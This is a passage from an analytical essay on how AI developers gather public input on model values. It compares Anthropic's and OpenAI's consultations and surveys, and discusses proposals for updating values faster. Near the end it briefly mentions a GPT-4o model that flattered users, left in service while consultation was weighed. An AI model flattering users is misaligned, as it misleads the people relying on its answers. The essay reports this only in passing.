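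Other results were probably not what the participants wanted. The constitution included a principle favouring the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for that statement may have been thinking of a menacing machine rather than a ghost story. Counting votes accurately cannot correct this kind of misunderstanding. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of how a model behaves, which could have revealed the problem before training.

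The model was an experiment, tested against the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude. Anthropic has since replaced that list of short instructions with a constitution written largely by its own staff, so the 2023 votes could influence the current document only through what the staff chose to keep.

### OpenAI's survey of specific responses

OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies before it revised its Model Spec in February 2025 (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025, describes a fuller process involving about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to show what people in any one of them want. Everyone had to read English, which probably favoured more educated people in countries such as Japan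 and Chile, although participants could explain their choices in their own language.

These participants judged specific responses instead of general statements. OpenAI chose prompts that people might reasonably disagree about. One, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for a sexually explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their ranking. They also scored OpenAI's criteria for judging the responses and wrote their own. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts.

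OpenAI generated three of the four responses to reflect different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. This reduces the problem Zhang and colleagues found, that a model's responses to the same request mostly lean towards the same values. But participants could only rank the four responses OpenAI gave them.

The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by how well they followed the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. Four responses make six pairs, so 80% agreement would leave about one pair per prompt in the opposite order.

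Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is consistent with the earlier project, where people agreed on general principles. Disagreement is easier to see when people have to choose between actual responses on contentious subjects.

OpenAI had trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec reflecting participants' views. Having the model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much difference the document makes. The 80% figure is also an average, so it could mean that everyone agreed with four-fifths of the rankings or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with nearly all of them.

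### Two ways of drafting changes

OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into new text for the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes. The Model Spec Ranker then re-ranked the responses under each proposed wording, and the process kept the wordings that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. One version gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations, and another gave it one conversation at a time. The proposals overlapped substantially.

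In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

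The automated method can handle far more responses, but it tends to select wording that changes how one model ranks them. Another model, or a member of OpenAI's staff, might understand the same words differently. The researcher's method depends more on one person's judgment about what hundreds of people meant. OpenAI says finding out for certain would require asking people about the proposed change and its effects, but it did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

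OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally. They considered the participants' preferences alongside safety policy, planned product changes and whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. They also considered harms that a ranking of single responses would not reveal, such as people using a permissive rule for large-scale manipulation. OpenAI says it is less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules than its lower-level defaults.

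### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for leaving out two other proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any political topic | Adopted | To clarify the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
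| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies to specific politicians, parties and campaigns. A one-sided essay on abortion for a debating class is now more clearly acceptable. Many participants also favoured more help with tailored political content, which might include rewriting that essay for a chosen group of wavering voters, but OpenAI rejected this.

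OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. A participant who ranks four responses to one request has little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent the same request a million times with different voters' details. The rule would also affect the voters who received those messages, even if they never used ChatGPT. The case for deferring erotica is similar where children might gain access to it, but it is a weaker reason for permanent refusal because better age checks could reduce the risk. OwnYourAI notes that allowing erotica for consenting adults was already consistent with OpenAI's intentions.

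Even so, these decisions are weak evidence that the public influenced OpenAI. The company distinguishes clarifications, where participants want something the Spec's principles already support, from changes of principle. The change to political content is a clarification, so the fact that participants favoured it does not show that they caused it. The same problem arises in Gilens and Page's data when average citizens get a policy they favour. Participants and OpenAI disagreed about the proposal for tailored political content, which makes it a better test, and OpenAI kept its own rule.

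The first changes appeared 16 days after OpenAI published the study, when it updated the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. According to the notes, "several other improvements" also came from the collective alignment process, so the political clarification may not have been the only change the process produced. These improvements are listed alongside clarifications to the sections on staying within safety limits and seeking the truth.

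The full input lag was longer than 16 days, because OpenAI had to collect and analyse the answers before publishing them. OpenAI has not said when the survey took place. Participants judged responses generated before OpenAI changed how its models handle unsafe requests, so part of the material was already out of date. Any change in ChatGPT's behaviour may have come even later.

OpenAI revised the Spec again in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. It also changed some default behaviour and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. No further round of collective alignment appears in the release notes for these later revisions. A change that participants helped bring about therefore lasts only as long as OpenAI's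 staff keep it in each rewrite.

### How much control the developers kept

Recruiting participants makes it much harder for a determined tenth of the population to look like a majority, but it does not reduce the influence of the company that pays for the exercise. In the 2023 project, the researchers chose the seed statements, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. In OpenAI's study, the company chose the prompts and responses, wrote the proposals and decided which to accept.

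Participants had more say over the agenda in Anthropic's 2023 project, because they could propose rules that nobody at the company had thought of. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria, but only for requests that OpenAI had selected. However, OpenAI's method tested people's views against concrete behaviour. A developer could combine the two by letting people propose principles, showing them how a model trained on those principles responds, and then asking them to vote again.

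Outsiders can also check the 2023 project's selection of statements more easily than OpenAI's internal review. The researchers published the anonymised votes and the code, so anyone can recalculate the scores or try a different cut-off. This limits a designer's ability to pick a defensible rule because it produces the desired result, which Baum identified as one of the hardest abuses to detect. OpenAI published its participants' data too, but outsiders cannot use it to reproduce how the review weighed participants' preferences against product plans and safety policy.

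Both exercises also concentrated on agreement. The Polis rule excluded statements that divided the groups, and OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants' disagreements reveal cultural divides and trade-offs that no single default can resolve, and suggests future work could define several defaults for people with different values. Several defaults might work for a chatbot's tone, but they would not settle whether a campaign may use ChatGPT to target voters, because that choice affects people besides the user.

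A developer probably needs some power to reject results, since participants could vote for something illegal or dangerous. But if it decides what counts as a good reason for rejection only after seeing the answers, it can keep the convenient results and reject the rest. Publishing the grounds for rejection before the survey would make this harder. OpenAI gave reasons for not adopting the proposals on tailored political content and erotica, but its participants, unlike people affected by an American federal rule, could not challenge those reasons in court.

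### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic's later survey is much larger but is less connected to how the company's models behave. For the first Anthropic Public Record, YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel in the United States, aged 16 and over. It set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June 2026 and plans to repeat the survey regularly.

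The sample is about 50 times as large as either of the others, which mainly makes it possible to compare states. The benefit for national results is smaller. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with about three for a random sample of 1,000 people. The larger sample does not correct for differences between people who join an online panel and people who don't.

Anthropic asked about hopes, fears, work and regulation. It wrote the lists of options, including 17 hopes and 20 possible harms, and the form of each question affected the results. Respondents chose only their top three hopes but could express concern about every harm, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" counted as worried. Because of these differences, the results do not show that fear of AI outweighs hope, even though 64% worried about job losses and 48% chose curing diseases as a top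 hope. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures.

The survey found that 71% of respondents wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. This result suits Anthropic, which helps fund a political campaign for stricter AI rules. But Anthropic's questions probably don't fully explain it, because Gallup also found strong support for safety rules in 2025.

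Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. This low trust is a problem for any consultation in which the company makes the final decision. Respondents might trust a company more if it promised to follow the public's answers, but the published results do not cover this.

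In its announcement, Anthropic calls public input "critical" and links the findings to its proposals for government policy, but names no procedure for using the answers to change Claude's constitution or training. Most of the answers would be hard to use this way. For example, 56% of respondents worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. Anthropic could respond by having Claude teach users to solve problems, by adding warnings, or by leaving the choice to each user. The survey does not show which of these options people would prefer.

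| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment study | Anthropic Public Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 51,993 Americans |
| Answers collected | 2023, exact dates not given | Before 27 August 2025, exact dates not given | 1 November to 11 December 2025 |
| Results published | Conference paper in June 2024, after an earlier blog post | 27 August 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
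| Change to a written specification | Experimental constitution | Model Spec, 12 September 2025 | None announced |
| Change to a public model | None reported in the paper | No date announced | None announced |

The Public Record is the only one of the three with published dates for both its survey and the release of its results. YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 people in less than six weeks, and Anthropic published the findings six months after the survey ended, though its staff may have used them earlier. During those six months, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 and withdrew GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, according to its release notes. General worries about jobs may change slowly enough for a six-month-old survey to remain useful, but people's views on a particular model could be out of date before publication.

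## Proposals for updating AI values faster

The age of the views behind a chatbot's rules depends on how often the developer asks people and how long it takes to act on their answers. Suppose a developer runs one round a year, and each round takes six months from collecting the answers to changing the chatbot. The views are six months old when they take effect and 18 months old when the next round replaces them, so their average age while in force is 12 months.

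In general, if a round takes *L* months and the developer starts a new one every *T* months:

average age of the views in force = *L* + *T*/2

Halving either figure in the example would save three months. If a developer asks only once, the views it collected keep ageing. By the end of November 2026, the answers to OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec were at least 15 months old.

The best AI model changes much faster than that. In *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had led by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

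How often a developer rewrites its specification is a better guide to how often it needs new public input than the seven-week figure. The lead often passes from one company to another, and Epoch AI counts any increase in score, even one too small to be statistically meaningful. A model that is better at mathematics can also follow the same rules on abortion as its predecessor. OpenAI's five revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026 came about three and a half months apart on average, though a revision may respond to a new product rather than to a change in public opinion.

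A developer can save time at three stages: collecting people's views, deliberating about them, and implementing the result.

### Refitting a jury of personal models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a method that saves time mainly on implementation. Freedman argues that if researchers had built AI in 1956 with the values of the time, and people had used it as widely as they use chatbots now, it would have held later generations to those values. Retraining could prevent this, but developers will put it off if it is expensive.

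Her method starts with shared reward components, each of which scores responses differently. The developer learns the components from many people's comparisons and gives each person a small set of weights, one for each component. As with the Moral Machine's voters, a person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its component scores.

Suppose one component measures how closely a response follows the user's request, and another measures how balanced it is. A one-sided essay on abortion scores 2 and −1 on these components, and a version that includes the opposing case scores 1 and 2. Someone who gives following requests a weight of 1 and balance a weight of 0.2 would prefer the one-sided essay, because the totals are 1.8 and 1.4. If their weight for balance were 1, the totals would be 1 and 3, and they would prefer the balanced version.

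When a user sends a request, the chatbot writes several candidate responses. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The developer has to choose that rule and can check how each juror voted. A pooled reward model, by contrast, behaves roughly like a Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

To update the jury, the developer asks new participants to compare responses to a few of the original questions. It keeps the components and estimates only the new people's weights, without retraining the chatbot. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough to estimate the weights.

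Freedman tested the method on simulated people. She used six components from a psychological questionnaire about morality: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and chose their weights for three centuries by hand. Three-quarters of her sixteenth-century participants were traditionalists who valued authority and purity highly and gave equality a negative weight. In the twenty-first century, 70% were progressives with roughly the opposite weights. The software estimated each person's weights from a set of comparisons, and the resulting models ordered pairs of new responses correctly 86–91% of the time.

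Juries of 30 then chose among ten responses to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. The table shows which response on women's rights won most often across 200 randomly drawn juries.

| Jury | Plurality or instant runoff | Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | Refuse equal rights | Refuse equal rights |
| 20th century | Extend the vote in steps to women who did war work | Extend the vote in steps to women who did war work |
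| 21st century | Equal rights without conditions | Equal rights without conditions |
| Equal numbers from each century | Refuse equal rights | Extend the vote in steps to women who did war work |

Plurality counts only first choices, and Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most one-to-one contests. For the mixed jury, the choice between these rules decides whether the chatbot refuses women equal rights. The result also depends on which jurors happen to be drawn, because under every rule at least a third of the mixed juries chose a different response from the one in the table. Across all three questions, the four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with a single-century jury but in only one of the three with a mixed jury.

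These results show that the software can recover preferences that Freedman put into it. They provide little evidence about whether it would follow real changes in opinion, since no real person took part. The test was also easier than real use, because the simulated people judged responses by exactly the six components that the method used. If people began to care whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, and no component measured this, no set of weights could express their concern. The developer would have to learn new components.

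Freedman also calculates how far a jury's preferences can be from the population's. In each period the developer recruits new jurors, and it keeps only those from the last *ω* periods. If the population's preferences move by at most *δ* in a period, then:

distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2

The distance is the smallest average change in jurors' preferences that would make the jury match the population. Estimation error comes from getting individual jurors' weights wrong, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures staleness and is calculated like the input lag. If the developer recruits every quarter and keeps each group of jurors for four quarters, their answers are 1.5 quarters old on average, so staleness adds at most 1.5*δ*. This assumes new answers take effect in the quarter when the developer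 collects them. If processing takes two more quarters, this bound rises to 3.5*δ*.

Keeping jurors for less time reduces staleness but leaves a smaller jury. With six components, the theory suggests that the developer would need roughly 32 times as many jurors to halve the sampling error. This works only if the developer recruits at random, because a larger jury does not correct for self-selection. Even a small error can change the result of a close vote.

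The method saves some time on collecting views, because each new juror answers few questions, and much more on implementation. It includes no deliberation. It leaves out people who never join a jury and people whose concerns the original components do not capture. The second group may be the people whose values have changed most.

### Living constitutions

A written specification can express things that a set of weights can't, but it takes longer to revise. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for national AI models developed in the public interest, using Denmark as their example. They argue that a country without a constitution for its model would probably end up with the norms of the large commercial developers.

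Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens suggest provisions and challenge existing ones, and that a committee of developers and randomly selected citizens decide what to adopt. The developers would then train the model on the resulting text and test it, and people's experience of the model would inform the next round of changes. The first draft would be based on existing sources, including European and Danish law, professional ethics and a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked values such as welfare, freedom and trust. This would avoid the need for a new consultation at the start, though a general commitment to freedom doesn't settle most disputes about chatbots.

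The committee gives each provision one of three labels. The examples here are illustrative.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Deliberation has produced agreement | The chatbot must not invent quotations |
| Contested | A group still disagrees about values after informed discussion | Whether to add the opposing case to a one-sided essay |
| Underdetermined | The text deliberately leaves the matter open | How to reconcile different countries' privacy laws |

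A contested provision contains both the main wording and the minority's, and records who supported each and why. Anthropic's 2023 project, by contrast, left out statements that divided the two groups. Recording such disagreements could save time later, because the next committee would have an alternative ready to consider. It would also show whether the same group kept losing. But the model still has to respond when a user's request falls under a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both positions, follow the main wording unless someone selects the other, or refer the matter to a person.

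They have tested the procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. In each of 100 rounds, citizens made 20 proposals and could also claim that existing provisions were contested. The committee could handle 20 items a round, so the proposals alone used all its capacity and every claim added to the queue. Even when all citizens acted in good faith, 465 items were waiting at the end, more than 23 rounds of work. About 23% of the harmless proposals had not made it into the constitution.

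Some simulated citizens attacked the process by proposing harmful provisions, and others by flooding it with false claims of disagreement. The constitution stayed sound in at least 95% of runs until more than 55% of citizens were proposing harmful provisions, or more than 80% were making false claims. Flooding let in a smaller amount of harmful text but caused far more delay. It left an average of 2,737 items in the queue across all levels of attack, more than the committee could process in the whole simulation.

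The protection against harmful proposals depends heavily on the assumption that every developer on the committee is honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were attackers, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% when developers held 75% of the seats, 58% when they held half, and 0% when they held a quarter. Developers' power is therefore a safeguard in the simulation, whereas one reason for consulting the public is to limit that power. The simulated attackers also never coordinate, and every provision is objectively either harmful or harmless, although provisions in real disputes about values can seldom be classified so clearly.

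A living constitution might shorten later rounds of deliberation, because the committee can revise one section at a time and reuse old minority wordings. It does little to speed up the collection of views, and the developer still has to train the model on each new text. People whose proposals are still in the queue have no influence. A lone dissenter also can't get a provision marked as contested, because an identifiable group has to disagree with it.

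### Language models in place of respondents

A developer could save almost all the time it spends collecting views by having a language model answer the survey. The developer would describe an invented person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Hindu woman who votes Democrat, ask how she would answer, and repeat this for thousands of other invented people.

Current evidence suggests that describing a demographic group to a model often changes its answers too little. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to keep the same viewpoint whichever group they were supposed to represent. Having the models generate a wider range of opinions first made their answers more diverse, but the answers still did not match real people's well.

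Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared a model's answers with American survey data for 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and young Democrats. Replacing the whole description of a person changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, so a prediction that was wrong by 20 percentage points would typically move by less than 0.4 points. The model held some information about how groups differ, and Robbani extracted estimates from its internal activity that were 21–31% closer to the survey. But these estimates barely indicated which groups agreed more on a given question. The model's internal information was weakest for groups defined by race and religion.

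Robbani mainly studied one small model, Mistral-7B, so newer and larger models may do better. But earlier research that Robbani cites found that a model's general ability did not predict how well it simulated people. If simulated members of a minority answer much like the other simulated people, the survey will show agreement that does not exist.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models that produced about 65,000 questionnaires, points out that simulated answers can have the wrong relationships between questions even when their averages are right. The software in Anthropic's 2023 project grouped people by patterns in their votes, so such errors could create false groups or hide real ones.

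Some researchers who work on simulation warn against relying on it for such decisions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cautions that models may reduce groups to caricatures, and recommends checking simulated answers against real population data before acting on them. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) rules out replacing human surveys with simulations in consequential decisions, partly because simulated answers may distort minority views.

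Checking a model's simulated survey answers against a new survey of real people would also use up much of the time saved. Without that check, the developer might not notice that opinion had changed since the model was trained, so answers collected in minutes could reflect views that are years old. Simulation is more useful for finding confusing questions before a real survey, because the answers the developer uses still come from people.

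Freedman's jurors are also simulations, but each is meant to be built from a real person's comparisons. That is a much better basis than a demographic description, though the person may still disagree with the simulated vote on a new question.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Sometimes a developer cannot wait for any consultation. For example, if OpenAI had convened a three-month citizens' panel on GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, users would have been left with the faulty model for those three months.

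One proposal would let developers make emergency decisions within limits that the public has agreed in advance. The developer would have to publish its reasons, and an independent body would then review the decision and could approve, change or reverse it. Decisions could take effect before deliberation, but collecting public input and deliberating on it would take as long as before.

If the emergency rule stays in force until somebody overturns it, the developer gains by delaying the review. An expiry date would reverse that incentive. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval generally has to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees. But in 2011 the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply to its operations in Libya because they did not amount to hostilities. A developer could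 stretch the word "emergency" in a similar way, which is a good reason to have someone else define it.

The reviewers also need the power to undo the decision, which participants in the European Commission's consultation on its intimate-imagery ban do not have. Even with that power, they cannot reverse every effect. OpenAI could easily restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but a later review cannot undo the harm to someone who acted on bad advice in the meantime. Only the developer has a say until the review takes place, so this approach suits temporary and reversible measures much better than lasting rules about political persuasion.

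### The case for slowness

People may change their answer to a question once they have thought about it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contrasts ordinary polls, which record people's immediate opinions, with the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In a deliberative poll, the organisers question a representative sample, give the participants information and time to discuss it in small groups, then question them again to see how their opinions changed.

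The participants in OpenAI's survey who wanted more help with tailored political messages might have changed their minds after discussing the risk of mass targeting, or they might have rejected OpenAI's concern. A quicker survey could not show which they would have done.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also expect broad public input to require deliberation in most cases, because few people affected by AI are experts. They want the public to have a say throughout development, including on whether to build a system for a particular use. Refitting a jury's weights cannot reopen that decision. As an alternative to deliberation, they suggest that organisations with technical expertise could represent the public. That would probably be faster, but it would again favour interests that are already well organised.

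Deliberation can also make participants less representative, because after several days of discussion they may no longer think like the public they came from. Revel and Pénigaud describe the result as what the public would think under better conditions, but people who never joined the discussion may not accept it as their own view. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, so they would use such results to guide decisions without making them binding. The effect of discussion also weakens the case for rapid tracking, because Freedman's formula measures the distance to people's current preferences and cannot show whether they would keep them after discussion.

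Fast updating can also respond to temporary changes in opinion. Suppose 45% of people normally support a rule, but a scandal raises this to 60% for one month. A developer that surveys people monthly and takes a month to act would adopt the rule just as support fell back to 45%. If it used the average of the last 12 months, support would peak at about 46% and the rule would not change. But if support rose permanently to 60%, the average would not pass 50% until the fifth month. Freedman's formula penalizes this delay but does not reward ignoring the temporary rise.

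Averaging also gives some protection against organised campaigns. If a developer recruits 30 jurors a month and uses only the latest group, a campaign that gets 16 supporters onto the jury has a majority. If the developer keeps each group for a year, the same 16 make up less than 5% of 360 jurors. Random selection makes it harder to place supporters on the jury, but a wealthy group can still advertise heavily just before a survey. It would have to pay for much more advertising to influence a year of surveys, especially if it did not know their dates.

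These arguments support giving people time to think and basing decisions on more than one moment. They do not justify every delay, since much of the time OSHA and the EU took was unrelated to public deliberation.

A developer can update values faster without giving participants less time to deliberate. Suppose the six-month round described earlier includes three months of discussion, the same length as the EU citizens' panel on democracy. If the developer cut the rest of the round from three months to one and ran two rounds a year instead of one, the average age of the views in force would fall from 12 months to seven. The developer would have to pay for twice as many panels.
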